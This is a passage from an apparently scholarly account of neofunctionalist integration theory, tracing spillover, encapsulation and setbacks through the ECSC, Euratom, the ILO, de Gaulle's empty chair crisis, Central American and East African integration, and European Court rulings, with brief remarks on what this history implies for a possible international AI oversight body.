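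Rosamond thinks later writers exaggerate the role of cultivated spillover in the original theory, and finds little more than hints of it in Haas and Lindberg. Niemann and Schmitter give it more weight, citing Haas's view that the Commission's mandate would grow as integration did, and Lindberg's that the Commission would gradually co-opt national elites. All three agree on the main point, that Haas expected governments to concede authority under pressure from people outside them.

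### From cheaper coal to a common transport policy

Haas's standard example of functional spillover is transport, and the record is full enough to follow the mechanism from start to finish.

The six member states removed customs duties on coal in 1953, but rail charges still put Lorraine steelworks at a disadvantage when they bought coke from the Ruhr. Railways charged less per kilometre on longer journeys, but restarted the calculation at the highest rate at each frontier. According to an account from the period in the CVCE archive, moving a ton of coke 363 km from Gelsenkirchen, in the Ruhr, to Homécourt, in Lorraine, cost 2,462 francs, while moving it 562 km from Gelsenkirchen to a German ironworks cost 1,813 francs. The French buyer paid more than twice as much per kilometre, so rail charges still protected German steelmakers after the duties were removed.

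The drafters of the treaty had anticipated this problem. One article banned freight rates that discriminated by country of origin or destination, and required railways to publish their rates or disclose them to the High Authority. But it left general transport policy to the member states, so the governments had to agree among themselves to end the break in rates at the frontier. They did so in January 1955 and signed an agreement on through rates for coal and steel that March.

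Barges and lorries also carried coal and steel, so rail was only part of the problem. The governments dealt with Rhine shipping, again by consent, in the ECSC's *Agreement concerning freight rates and conditions* (1958). Road haulage was harder. Dutch hauliers and barge owners made much of their living from cross-border traffic at privately negotiated prices, and the Dutch government resisted publishing rates for years. In 1961 the High Authority ordered members to ensure that transport rates, including road haulage rates, were either published or disclosed to it. Commercial Motor's *Publication of rates the background* reports that the Court upheld the order in July 1962.

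Meanwhile, parliamentarians began asking for more than fair rates for coal and steel. In the mid-1950s, the transport committee of the Community's Assembly argued that the treaty's transport clauses had a built-in momentum that obliged the six member states to take common measures beyond the treaty's limits. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which represented more countries, wanted a standing European transport committee modelled on the High Authority. Many members of both bodies already favoured a united Europe, so their claims about what coal and steel required are not neutral evidence. Even so, the governments wrote a common transport policy into the EEC treaty in 1957.

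The transport policy then made very little progress. In Commercial Motor's *Albert Coppe* (1971), Coppé, a Belgian Commissioner who had served on the first High Authority, said the Commission had still not settled how to charge for roads and railways, how governments should finance their railways, or which working conditions should apply to lorry drivers and bargemen. He warned that the balanced development of the policy was in danger. The Council adopted little of it until the mid-1980s.

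Transport supports the first half of Haas's argument, that a shared task exposes problems outside its scope, but it is poor evidence for the second half, that those problems lead to wider integration. The governments solved the steelmakers' problem with an agreement that covered only coal and steel. Once coke crossed the frontier at a through rate, steelmakers had less reason to campaign for a common policy on lorries. The agreement of March 1955 remained in force until the European Union's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2001) ended it. A limited fix can last for decades and relieve the pressure for a broader one.

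### Where Haas expected spillover, and where he did not

In his 1961 article *International Integration*, Haas asked whether the techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations in New York. Rosamond summarises the conditions that Haas set for integration to take hold. The societies should be pluralist, with many organised groups competing for influence, as well as economically developed and similar in ideology. Their governments should also delegate some real authority to an institution with an "inherently expansive" task, meaning one that keeps leading into neighbouring fields.

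Each condition supports part of the mechanism. Political spillover needs unions and businesses that are free to organise and change sides. Functional spillover needs economies with enough industry for one sector's problems to disturb another. Governments with incompatible ideologies will struggle to find packages that suit everyone. The United Nations of 1961 met all these conditions poorly. Its communist members allowed no independent interest groups, many of its newest members had little industry, and the Cold War divided its membership. Ruggie and colleagues quote Haas's conclusion that integration elsewhere would follow "impulses peculiar to" each region and would not reveal a universal law.

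Haas and Schmitter added further conditions in 1964, while comparing Europe with Latin America. They considered how much the members already traded and dealt with each other, how well their leaders adapted in a crisis, and whether officials or politicians made most of the decisions. So Haas had tied his theory to a particular kind of region before the first serious setback in Europe. Anyone who uses it to predict the growth of a worldwide AI agency is applying it where he expected much less spillover.

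In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas predicted that a political community would emerge in Europe before the end of the EEC's transitional period, which meant by the end of 1969. He defined a political community as a condition in which groups and individuals show more loyalty to their central institutions than to any other political authority. No such community existed in 1969, and none exists now.

Scholars disagree about how much the failed prediction matters. Ruggie and colleagues, four friends and former students of Haas, maintain that the theory had no timetable and that critics wrongly read automatic progress into it. Niemann and Schmitter say that Haas did at first think spillover would be automatic, and they cite the page with the deadline. Schmitter co-wrote both accounts. The second is more convincing about Haas's 1958 book, although Niemann and Schmitter fairly add that Haas and Lindberg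 had stopped predicting an end state by the early 1960s. Jeffrey Hart's biographical entry *Haas, Ernst B* gives a more defensible version, in which governments integrate further sectors if they see a benefit and if the losses from going back would outweigh the benefit of regaining sovereignty. This version predicts much less, because either condition can fail. Haas later called the theory obsolescent.

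### The two Communities of 1957

In the mid-1950s Monnet expected more from Euratom than from the common market. Atomic energy was new, so few established firms had national markets to defend. Reactors were expensive enough to make sharing attractive, and the Suez crisis of 1956 showed how easily Europe could lose its oil. A general common market looked far too ambitious for governments so soon after the army treaty collapsed.

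Euratom's supply agency had first claim on uranium mined in the six countries and the sole right to sign contracts for importing it. Euratom formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in bombs, and its inspectors could go anywhere, at any time, to check that nobody had diverted civilian material. It also had its own research budget and laboratories.

Euratom stalled within a few years. Oil was cheap and uranium plentiful, so few people needed the supply agency. France and West Germany backed different reactor designs and spent far more on their own programmes than on the joint one. France was also building a bomb, which it tested in 1960, and Euratom's inspectors could not check military material. When Étienne Hirsch, Euratom's second president, tried to assert its independence, President Charles de Gaulle refused to reappoint him. Euratom became encapsulated, meaning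 that its inspectors still check nuclear material today but their work never led to a common energy policy.

The EEC began with a weaker executive but grew quickly. By July 1962 its members had halved their tariffs on each other's industrial goods, well ahead of the treaty's schedule, and had agreed on a common farm policy. Haas's account of bargaining explains how the EEC's breadth helped. Germany could accept a costly deal on farming because it was gaining a market for its machinery. Euratom covered only atomic energy, so a government that lost an argument there could not gain something in another sector in return. The EEC also gave farmers, manufacturers, shopkeepers and unions in every member state reasons to organise. Euratom dealt mainly with a few national atomic agencies, which saw it as a rival.

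Euratom and the EEC are useful to compare because they had the same members and began on the same day, but the comparison is imperfect. Cheap oil would have hurt even a well-designed atomic agency, and de Gaulle soon obstructed the EEC too. Nor does narrowness alone explain Euratom's weakness, since the Coal and Steel Community was also narrow and still created demands in other fields. Coal and steel went into almost everything Europe made in 1952, while atomic power supplied almost none of its energy in 1958. Spillover seems to depend more on how many industries rely on an agency's task, and how many organised groups care about it, than on the breadth of the agency's mandate.

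An AI oversight body could resemble either the Coal and Steel Community or Euratom. Many industries now rely on AI systems, as they once relied on steel. But a body that only tests the most advanced models would deal mainly with a handful of companies and their governments, which is much closer to Euratom's position. Euratom's inspectors had more power than most proposals would give such a body.

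## The ILO, de Gaulle's boycott and Haas's retreat, 1964 to 1979

Haas expected far less spillover worldwide than in Western Europe, and he went to Geneva to test this by studying the International Labour Organization (ILO). Governments had founded the ILO in 1919, as part of the peace settlement, to set common standards for working hours, safety and the treatment of workers. Its records covered more than forty years, and in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) Haas asked whether its practical work was leading towards a system that would supersede nation-states.

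### Forty years of labour conventions

Each member of the ILO sends four delegates to its annual conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. Each delegate votes separately, so employers and unions help to write the rules. A two-thirds majority can adopt a convention, which is a treaty on a subject such as night work or the minimum age for going to sea. Governments must then submit the convention to their own legislatures, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

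In *Beyond the nation state*, an introduction to the book's reissue, Ruggie (2008), Haas's son Peter and two others explain why Haas chose to study the ILO. It had a long history, and its work on labour, capital and the welfare state involved the same social groups that had driven integration in Europe. Haas had meant to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. But Peter, then a child, had bronchitis all winter in Geneva, so the family went home early and Haas never finished the second study.

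Haas examined whether the ILO's members and staff agreed on its purpose, and how far its secretariat and head could act independently of governments. He also coded the conventions it had produced since 1919. By his theory, a common institution with its own staff and interest groups inside it should have drawn governments into wider commitments over time. The ILO had done some of this, as it had built up a meaningful body of labour law, and unions and other private organisations had formed a network around it. But Ruggie and colleagues report that the conventions produced few of the other consequences Haas had predicted.

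The main reason was that the delegates wanted different things. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected that the Soviet "employers" were state managers, and Western unions made much the same objection to the Soviet unions. The secretariat could not find a common interest to upgrade when the delegates disagreed about what a union was. Everyone would agree to vocational training and technical advice, and under David Morse, the American who ran the ILO from 1948, the secretariat did more and more of both. Robert Cox, a former ILO official quoted by Ruggie, called the result the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services".

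The ILO should have been an easy case for Haas's theory, because almost no other worldwide agency lets interest groups vote. Its failure to rise above its members' politics is therefore stronger evidence against the theory. Ruggie, however, now thinks the ILO's structure and revolutionary origins make it too unusual to represent global agencies in general. The ILO's later history fits Haas's finding. In 1977 the United States, which paid a quarter of the budget, withdrew, complaining that the ILO had become politicised and that delegates from some countries did not really represent workers or employers. The ILO had to cut its programmes, and the United States returned in 1980. The ILO did not govern the United States, which could leave for more than two years with little harm to itself.

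### The empty chair

The more damaging test came in Europe. In the spring of 1965 the European Commission had to propose a new way of paying for the common farm policy, because the existing arrangement ran out on 30 June. Walter Hallstein, the German law professor who led the Commission, used the deadline to ask for more. Under his plan, member states would keep sharing the cost of farm support, but from July 1967 customs duties and farm levies on imports from outside the Community would go directly to the Community instead of to national treasuries. Because national parliaments would lose control of that money, the European Parliament would gain a say over how the Community spent it. The Council would find it hard to overrule Parliament when the Commission took Parliament's side.

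This was close to a textbook case of cultivated spillover. France had more to gain from the farm policy than any other member, and the Commission tied that policy to two things President de Gaulle disliked, expecting him to accept them in return. Hallstein made matters worse by describing the plan to the Parliament before formally sending it to the governments.

De Gaulle rejected the terms. In the earlier farm talks, the ministers had stopped the clock so that they could keep negotiating past the deadline. This time Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, who was chairing, closed the meeting at about two in the morning on 1 July. France recalled its permanent representative from Brussels. Its ministers stopped attending the Council and its officials stayed away from most of the committees, which is why historians call the episode the empty chair crisis.

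At a press conference in September, de Gaulle made clear that his objection went beyond farm money. Under the Rome treaty, the Council would decide many more questions by weighted majority from 1 January 1966. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. France alone would lose 13 to 4, and France with Luxembourg would still lose 12 to 5. De Gaulle refused to let other governments impose a policy on France by majority vote.

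The boycott was never total. French officials kept existing policies running, and France made the tariff cut due on 1 January 1966 on time. Inside France, a group with a stake in a common policy also tried to punish its own government for obstructing it, much as Haas had said such groups would. The main farmers' union had come to depend on the common agricultural policy, and before the presidential election of December 1965 it urged its members not to vote for de Gaulle. He failed to win in the first round but beat François Mitterrand in the second. Nobody can say how many votes he lost because of the union's appeal, since he also had a pro-European rival in the centre and had barely campaigned.

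The six foreign ministers reached a settlement in Luxembourg in January 1966 that left their disagreement over majority voting unresolved. They agreed that when a majority could decide a question but a member had very important interests at stake, they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that in such cases the discussion must go on until all six agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the ministers recorded the difference in the text, noting that it need not stop the Community from resuming work. They also asked the Commission to consult governments before adopting important proposals, and not to publicise them before governments had seen them.

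This "Luxembourg compromise" had no legal force and did not amend the treaty, but in practice it gave every member a veto. For the next decade and a half, ministers seldom voted except on the budget and routine farm business, and the Commission learned to draft proposals that no member would want to block. Haas had written in 1964 that treaty texts were a poor guide to the Council because its members' negotiating habits mattered more than its formal rules. He hoped those habits would lead diplomats to integrate further than the rules required, but after Luxembourg they integrated much less than the rules allowed.

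Haas later treated the boycott as a bargaining move. In a footnote to *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he noted that de Gaulle had threatened to block the others until he got some concession, and had reduced his demands once they offered him something. Later events bear this out. The governments agreed on farm finance in May 1966 and completed the customs union in July 1968, eighteen months early. De Gaulle resigned in 1969, and in 1970 the six gave the Community its own revenue and the Parliament a limited role in the budget. These were the two parts of Hallstein's package that de Gaulle had refused, and they passed five years late in a weaker form, while the veto lasted much longer.

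### Hoffmann's line between economics and security

Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist who had grown up in France, thought de Gaulle's insistence on sovereignty was no accident, though many people blamed the crisis on the general's stubbornness. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) called the nation-state "a factor of international non-integration". His argument depends on the kind of loss a government is willing to risk.

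Governments can estimate and divide the gains and losses from economic integration. A minister who gives way on wheat can ask for something on machine tools, and governments can correct a bad bargain the next year. Hoffmann called such matters low politics and accepted that integration could go a long way in them. In foreign policy and defence, which he called high politics, no concession elsewhere makes up for losing control, because a government that is wrong about its security may not get another chance. States therefore prefer self-reliance, even when it has serious drawbacks, to a joint policy whose direction they cannot predict.

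Hoffmann added that the six had come to the common market with different pasts and different commitments outside Europe. France was building its own nuclear force and wanted distance from Washington. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and relied on American troops. When the two countries signed a friendship treaty in 1963, the West German parliament added a preamble affirming the alliance with the United States, which removed much of what de Gaulle had wanted from the treaty. The Commission could not have brokered a compromise between these positions. Hoffmann thought integration might have gone differently if the six had been able to ignore the rest of the world and concentrate on building a community.

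Haas denied that anyone could draw Hoffmann's line between "high" and "low" politics so clearly, and he expected European integration to cross it. He gave his fullest reply in a survey of the field, *The Study of Regional Integration* (Haas 1970). There he took up the German scholar Karl Kaiser's suggestion that "high" and "low" describe governments' attitudes, not the subjects themselves. A government can treat the same subject as routine in one decade and vital in the next. Scholars should then ask when and why attitudes shift, a question Haas thought Hoffmann's distinction hid. He listed "high politics" among the "mythical animals" that his colleagues ought to give up.

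Kaiser's point is a good one. Coal and steel were war materials in 1950 and ordinary industries by 1965, and the great crisis of the 1960s started with farm levies. Yet Hoffmann could have answered that de Gaulle was content with a common farm policy. He fought over the Commission's income and the loss of his veto, so he resisted a higher level of authority in a field where he welcomed more scope. Hoffmann was the better forecaster for the period up to 1979, during which the members pooled no authority over defence and only consulted one another on foreign policy. Kaiser's version matters more for a new subject such as AI, which one government may treat as a question of product safety and another as a question of military strength.

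### Central America and East Africa

Haas wanted to know whether other regions could integrate as Europe had. In 1961 he hired Philippe Schmitter, a graduate student, largely because he had heard that Schmitter spoke Spanish, and sent him to study two Latin American trade groups. One was the Central American Common Market, which Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua set up by treaty in December 1960 and Costa Rica joined soon afterwards.

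The Central American Common Market did very well for several years. Trade among its five members rose from about $33 million in 1960 to nearly $300 million in 1970. But new factories tended to go to Guatemala and El Salvador, while Honduras bought their products at prices that tariffs kept high and sold them little in return. Honduras also had some 300,000 Salvadoran settlers, and in 1969 its government began to drive many of them off the land. That July, Honduras and El Salvador fought a war of about a hundred hours, known as the Football War, which killed at least two thousand people. Honduras closed its section of the Pan-American Highway to Salvadoran goods, and at the end of 1970 it put tariffs back on imports from the other members.

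Gazol Moncada notes in a thesis on Central American integration that the war is one of the most common explanations for what went wrong. In a footnote to *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970), Schmitter argued that violence of this kind, unconnected with enforcing regional decisions, did not disprove the theory. That is a fair point, though the countries were already quarrelling over who gained from the market. Trade among the five kept growing through the 1970s, partly under bilateral agreements, but movement towards common policies stopped. A review article, *Latin American Regional Integration*, describes verdicts on the market as mixed.

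East Africa is the more striking case because it started out so integrated. Under British rule Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika (later Tanzania) had a customs union, a single currency, and joint railways, harbours, posts, airline and income tax collection, which was more than the six members of the European Economic Community shared at the time. In June 1963 their leaders announced that they would federate by the end of the year. They could not agree on terms, and by 1966 each country had its own currency.

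Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania tried again in 1967 with a treaty that created the East African Community. Kenya had most of the industry, so the treaty let the other two tax some Kenyan goods to protect their own factories, and set up a development bank that lent them the larger share of its money. These were sensible answers to the problem that had hurt Honduras, but they were too small to satisfy anyone. In January 1971 Idi Amin seized power in Uganda, and President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to meet him. The treaty gave the main decisions to the three presidents, who never met again as the Community's governing body. The joint airline broke up early in 1977, Tanzania closed its border with Kenya, and the Community ended that summer when the partners failed to agree on a budget. They did not finish dividing its property until 1984.

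This is limited evidence about incremental integration, because Britain had built most of the shared services without consulting the people who used them. Still, a common currency and a common railway are among the hardest things to undo in a modern economy, and three governments dismantled both within about a dozen years.

Scholars disagreed about why Europe had escaped such quarrels. Hansen (1969), in *Regional Integration*, thought market forces had spread the gains fairly evenly there, so nobody had to argue over shares. Haas objected that Europe had subsidised miners, railways and farmers. He thought the Europeans had avoided a crisis by negotiating package deals that protected groups who would have lost in a free market. The two explanations are compatible, since package deals are easier to reach when the economy is growing and every group can gain something.

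Schmitter's *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) lists other advantages of Western Europe that he and Haas had taken for granted: democratic government in every member state, freedom to organise across borders, gains that went to different countries at different times, and a separate organisation, NATO, to handle security. Abdul Jalloh, who studied integration in Africa, called the conditions Haas and Schmitter had listed both irrelevant and incomplete there. Schmitter conceded only that the conditions might need different weights.

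### What Haas withdrew

Haas changed his mind in stages. In 1967 he conceded that de Gaulle had proved his predictions wrong, and asked how wrong they were. Niemann and Schmitter trace two of his corrections to the preface he wrote for the 1968 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*. He now thought he had seriously erred in ignoring the world outside Europe. He had also left no room for what he called the dramatic political actor, a leader who puts national greatness ahead of economic gain. People who support a common body for its benefits will do so only while the benefits last, and a leader like de Gaulle can offer them another cause.

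In the 1970 article, Haas also dropped the shift of loyalties from his definition of integration, agreeing with the American scholar Joseph Nye's criticism of it. He described the subject more modestly as the study of how and why states voluntarily give up part of their sovereignty to neighbours. He no longer assumed that integration had one destination. It might produce something like a state, or equally what he called asymmetrical overlap, where many bodies hold authority over different subjects for different groups of countries and none of them is in charge. He noted that military alliances had produced very little lasting integration outside defence, even when they had standing headquarters. He called this work "pretheorizing" because he no longer thought he had a theory.

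Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* in 1975. According to Cocks's *Towards a Marxist Theory of European Integration* (1980), Haas held that rapid changes in technology and communications had left European governments with global problems that European answers no longer solved. Haas's 1976 article sets out three assumptions that were no longer true.

By the mid-1970s the Community was a mixture of common policies, ministers' committees and summit meetings that fitted no known plan, and Haas did not expect it to settle into the recognisable set of institutions that the theory had assumed integration would produce. When Arab oil producers embargoed the Netherlands in 1973, France and Britain sought supplies of their own, although the theory had assumed that governments forced to choose would favour their regional partners over outsiders. The theory had also assumed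 that governments would decide things in small, separate steps without much thought for where they led, but Haas now saw them trying, clumsily, to deal with several linked problems at once. When France and West Germany agreed on joint measures against recession in 1975, for example, they planned to coordinate them with American economic policy and with negotiations with poorer countries. Haas borrowed the word "turbulence" from the management literature to describe the confusion that governments were trying to cope with.

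Haas kept more of the theory than his title suggests. He still thought that people pursue their interests through common bodies, can learn to see those interests differently, and make decisions with unplanned consequences. He also maintained that governments had behaved as the theory expected before 1968, so he was limiting it to that period rather than declaring it false for the years he first studied. That is a more careful verdict than "refuted", but a theory that its author can retire whenever governments change their behaviour is hard to prove wrong. Mattli (2005) finds several of Haas's insights useful for other regions, but thinks methodological flaws in the later work did much to keep them out of the literature on those regions.

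Ruggie and colleagues observe that once Haas had called the approach he founded obsolescent, hardly anyone else could defend it. Only one of the ten contributors to the main collection on regional integration, published in 1971, was still writing on the subject ten years later.

### Schmitter's alternatives to spillover

Schmitter persisted, and responded to the failures by treating spillover as only one of several ways a body's scope and level could change and asking what determines which one occurs. Each of the main alternatives occurred at least once in the 1960s and 1970s.

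| Result | Scope | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill-around | wider | unchanged | From 1970 the EEC's foreign ministers met to compare foreign policies, outside the treaties and by consensus |
| Build-up | unchanged | higher | In 1970 the six gave the Community its own revenue and its Parliament some power over the budget, without adding new tasks |
| Muddle-about | wider | lower | In 1972 the Central American secretariat published plans reaching well beyond trade, while the market's governing council had stopped working |
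| Spill-back | narrower | lower | The East African Community lost its joint services and then closed in 1977 |
| Encapsulation | unchanged | unchanged | The European Free Trade Association, founded in 1960 by Britain and six others, removed industrial tariffs by the end of 1966 and stayed a free trade area |

Some cases are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Euratom kept its inspectors while governments ran down its research, so it was encapsulated in inspection and spilling back in research. Schmitter's terms have also changed in meaning. Niemann and Schmitter use muddle-about for members who carry on without adjusting their institutions, and this is hard to distinguish from encapsulation.

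In Schmitter's account, little changes until there is a crisis, when a common body disappoints its members and they have to decide again what it should do and how much authority it should have. The disappointment may come from outside or from the body's own work. Members may think the gains are unfairly shared, or grow envious as closer dealings show them exactly how well their partners are doing. They may also find that they cannot keep one issue separate from the next, or cannot settle an issue without involving countries outside the group.

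If all members are content, none will ask for change and the organization will stay as it is, as the European Free Trade Association did because it worked. A moderately dissatisfied member may ask for more integration, such as a fund to compensate it. A very dissatisfied member will withdraw, and Schmitter adds that a single defection typically halts the whole process, as Honduras's very nearly did. Integration therefore grows only within a fairly narrow range of dissatisfaction. Schmitter also thought, based on his fieldwork in Central America, that success could do harm if it came too quickly, because governments with weak administrations cannot absorb rapid change.

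Schmitter expected encapsulation to be the normal outcome. When a body meets its members' minimum needs, they seal it off and leave it alone, and he thought that hundreds and perhaps thousands of international arrangements had ended this way. When a body keeps growing, more people notice and more object. He says the theory's answer to whether spillover will occur is "it depends".

This account is much more believable than Haas's of 1958, but much harder to test. Schmitter's model has about a dozen interacting causes, several of which change direction past some unknown threshold, and Stumpf concludes that nobody could put it into measurable form. Schmitter complains that hardly anyone used it. One of its simpler claims, though, bears on whether gradual growth can be undone: withdrawal is easiest at the beginning, before members have invested in a common body and built their habits around it.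 If so, a body that survives its first few crises should be increasingly safe. But the East African railways and posts had decades of investment behind them when the three governments split them up.

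## The European court, the single market and the euro, 1963 to 2004

Integration theory went out of fashion in the 1970s, partly because governments had kept their vetoes and little seemed to be happening in Brussels. Meanwhile, the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg was giving Community law far more force inside the member states than most of their governments had expected. It did so in small disputes over import duties, electricity bills and spirits.

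### An import duty and an electricity bill

The governments that signed the Treaty of Rome gave the Community modest means of enforcing it. One government could take another to the Court, but this almost never happened. The Commission could also take a government to the Court, but did so sparingly until the late 1970s. A national judge unsure what Community law meant could also pause a case and ask the Court, which would interpret the law and send the case back. Stone Sweet (2005), in *European Integration and the Legal System*, explains that governments wanted this "preliminary reference" to keep national courts consistent with each other and did not mean to let citizens use it against them.

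In 1960 Dutch customs charged the transport firm Van Gend en Loos 8 per cent duty on a chemical from West Germany, up from 3 per cent. The treaty barred members from raising duties on each other's goods. The firm complained to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the Court whether a private company could rely on the treaty. The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments argued that it could not, because a treaty binds states and only the Commission or another state could complain of a breach. The Court disagreed in *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), holding that states had limited their sovereign rights for the benefit of a new legal order, whose subjects included their own nationals. Under the resulting principle, called direct effect, individuals can enforce clear and unconditional treaty rules in their national courts.

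Direct effect would have given people little protection if a national parliament could override a treaty right by passing a new law. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire from its state-owned successor, ENEL, and argued that the nationalisation broke the Treaty of Rome. Italy's constitutional court had already held that the nationalisation law prevailed because parliament had passed it after ratifying the treaty. In *Flaminio Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court held that Community law took precedence over national law and that membership involved a permanent limitation of sovereign rights. The treaty had no equivalent of the clause in the United States constitution that puts federal law above state law.

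The judges' main argument was the practical one that if any state could exempt itself from a treaty rule by passing a law, the rules would soon differ from country to country (European Parliament researchers' note, EPRS, *Costa v Enel judgment*, 2024). Costa himself gained little, because the Court found that most of the rules he relied on gave individuals no enforceable rights, and it left the Milan judge to decide whether Italy had broken the rule on monopolies.

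In 1978 the Court added that every national judge must set aside a conflicting national law without waiting for a parliament or a constitutional court to remove it. The Court had written in 1963 that states had limited their sovereignty "within limited fields", but by 1991 it wrote that they had done so "in ever wider fields".

### Why litigants and judges cooperated

The Court could not enforce any of this by itself, since national judges could ignore it. One explanation for their cooperation, which Stone Sweet credits to the legal scholars Eric Stein and Joseph Weiler, is that the new doctrines gave them power. In most member countries ordinary judges had no authority to set aside a statute, but now even a local magistrate could do so by asking the Court in Luxembourg. Stone Sweet's own explanation is that judges want to clear their caseload, so they learned to use Community law only if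 they saw many disputes involving it.

Importers had reason to sue because asking a judge to disregard a national rule could be quicker than persuading a government to change it. Some litigants cared more about the rule than about the case. Mattli and Slaughter (1996), in *Constructing the European Community Legal System from the Ground Up*, borrow Marc Galanter's distinction between "one-shotters", who want to win a single dispute, and "repeat players", who will accept a loss today for a better rule later. Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian air hostess, gave her name to three cases, one of which made the treaty's promise of equal pay for women enforceable in national courts. She took no active part in the cases, which a feminist lawyer ran as test cases.

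Large companies also used litigation as a long-term strategy. British retailers, who could make up to 23 per cent of their turnover from Sunday trading, argued that a ban on it reduced imports from the Community. They eventually lost, but they kept their shops open and made large profits while the courts considered the argument. In France, the tobacco companies Philip Morris and Rothmans brought the case in which the highest administrative court accepted that Community directives, which each state must write into its own law, could have direct effect.

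National courts sent the European Court 9 references in 1968 and 119 in 1978, according to *Europe Before the Court* (Burley and Mattli, 1993). The questions also came to cover more subjects. Farming and the free movement of goods accounted for about 60 per cent of them in 1970–74 but about 22 per cent in 1995–98, by which time judges were asking about taxes, pensions, pollution and sex discrimination.

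The system took much longer to become secure. Italy's constitutional court let ordinary judges set aside conflicting national law only in 1984, and France's highest administrative court did not accept precedence over later statutes until 1989. *Revolutionizing European law*, a history of the Van Gend en Loos case, describes the system as highly fragile until a new treaty, the Single European Act of 1986, pushed reluctant governments and courts to accept it. Stone Sweet argues that the Court's doctrines came first and led to the treaty. The two accounts are compatible if the doctrines and the treaty strengthened each other, but they make it harder to say that the judges secured the system alone.

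Governments could have overruled the Court by amending the treaty, but every government had to agree and every country then had to ratify the change. A small state that benefited from open markets had no reason to help a large one escape a ruling. Weiler suggested that governments also found it easier to tolerate strict enforcement of the Community laws they had accepted because, after the Luxembourg compromise, each could block new ones it disliked.

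### From whisky to the single market

In 1970 a trader named Dassonville brought a dozen bottles of Johnnie Walker into Belgium from France without the certificate of origin that Belgian law required, and Belgium prosecuted him. The treaty banned import quotas and measures of "equivalent effect", and Britain argued before the Court that the ban covered only rules that actually reduced imports. In 1974 the Court instead held that any trading rule that could hinder trade between members, "directly or indirectly, actually or potentially", counted as a quota unless the state could justify it. Stone Sweet thinks the governments would certainly have rejected this reading if they had been asked to vote on it.

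Justifying a rule was also difficult. Two years later, in a case about repackaged Valium, the Court required national judges to ask whether a government could protect public health just as well with a rule that restricted trade less. The Court then suggested some less restrictive rules itself.

The most famous case concerned Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur that German rules kept off the market because it was too weak. The rule applied to German drinks too, so Germany could say it did not discriminate. The German government also argued that weak spirits encouraged people to get used to alcohol. In 1979 the Court rejected Germany's justifications and saw no valid reason why a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state should not be sold in the others. This principle became known as mutual recognition. A state could still regulate its own producers, but it needed a good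 reason to apply the same rules to imports.

The Commission quickly turned this ruling into policy. Previously it had tried to write one European standard for each product, which needed unanimous votes and could take years. It now announced that it would propose common standards only where a state had a good reason for keeping imports out. It also began to sue governments over such trade barriers. Of the cases it brought between the Cassis judgment and the signing of the Single European Act, 46 ended in a judgment, and governments lost 85 per cent of those. Governments settled 36 more before the Court could rule.

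The Court's rulings on trade barriers are fairly strong evidence against Geoffrey Garrett's version of some critics' claim that it favoured the most powerful members. Garrett, an American political scientist, argued that the Court would avoid challenging strong governments in sectors that mattered to them. Stone Sweet tested this on the trade-barrier cases that came from national judges. Traders won 108 of the 216 cases with a clear result, and did best against Germany, where they won 60 per cent. The Commission's written arguments matched the outcome about 85 per cent of the time, while the governments' were a poor guide to it. However, a count of wins and losses misses cases where a judge avoided trouble through the wording of a ruling.

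By the early 1990s shopkeepers were using the Dassonville formula to challenge ordinary rules on opening hours and advertising, and many national judges had quietly stopped applying it in full. In 1993 the Court narrowed its reading of the ban, holding that it did not cover most rules on how and when shops sell goods.

### Did law follow trade?

Burley and Mattli were the first to argue at length that neofunctionalism explained European legal integration, though Haas and his colleagues had mostly ignored the Court. In their account, private litigants, national judges and the European Court each pursued their own interests in a field that politicians regarded as technical. Each ruling widened the scope for the next, and people adjusted their expectations to the new rules. Haas had expected economics to hide the political character of integration, but Burley and Mattli thought law had hidden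 it. They argued that this worked only as long as judges kept to legal reasoning, because a court that openly pursued a political programme would lose the protection that law gave it.

Three years later Mattli and Slaughter (Burley had changed her name) conceded that their theory had become "a tale tailored for success", which described how integration happens but not when it will. The theory could not explain why Belgian judges accepted the Court's doctrines long before French ones did. They also dropped the assumption that a state has a single interest, since a country's courts and its ministers may want different things.

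Stone Sweet and Brunell (1998) tested the theory statistically, using almost 3,000 references that national courts had made to the European court since 1961. They expected trade to create disputes, disputes to create references, and references to produce rulings that made further trade easier. Their first test compared countries, with Belgium and Luxembourg counted as one. A country's average trade with other members accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in its average number of references per year, and explained it better than the alternatives they tried, including population and national income.

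Eleven data points are few, so they also analysed each country in each year, which gave 246 observations. Trade alone accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in references. Adding a marker for the years after 1969 raised this to 77 per cent. In those years, a typical country made seven or eight more references a year than its trade would predict. They concluded that governments reacted to integration but did not control it.

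The test's weak point is its marker, which cannot separate the spread of the Court's doctrines around 1970 from the effect of the treaty's ban on trade barriers. The ban took full effect on 1 January 1970, on a timetable the governments had chosen themselves. Trade and litigation also both rose steadily for thirty years, as did many other things, although the researchers say they adjusted for this.

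Stone Sweet, working with Wayne Sandholtz, Neil Fligstein and others, extended the work to lobbying and legislation in sixteen policy fields up to 1998. They found that new laws drew lobbyists to Brussels, and that fields with more lobbyists then produced more laws, much as Haas had predicted. They found no significant link between lobbying and trade, or between lobbying and litigation. Over time, lawsuits came to depend less on trade and more on the growing body of Community law, which fits the idea that making rules leads to disputes about them.

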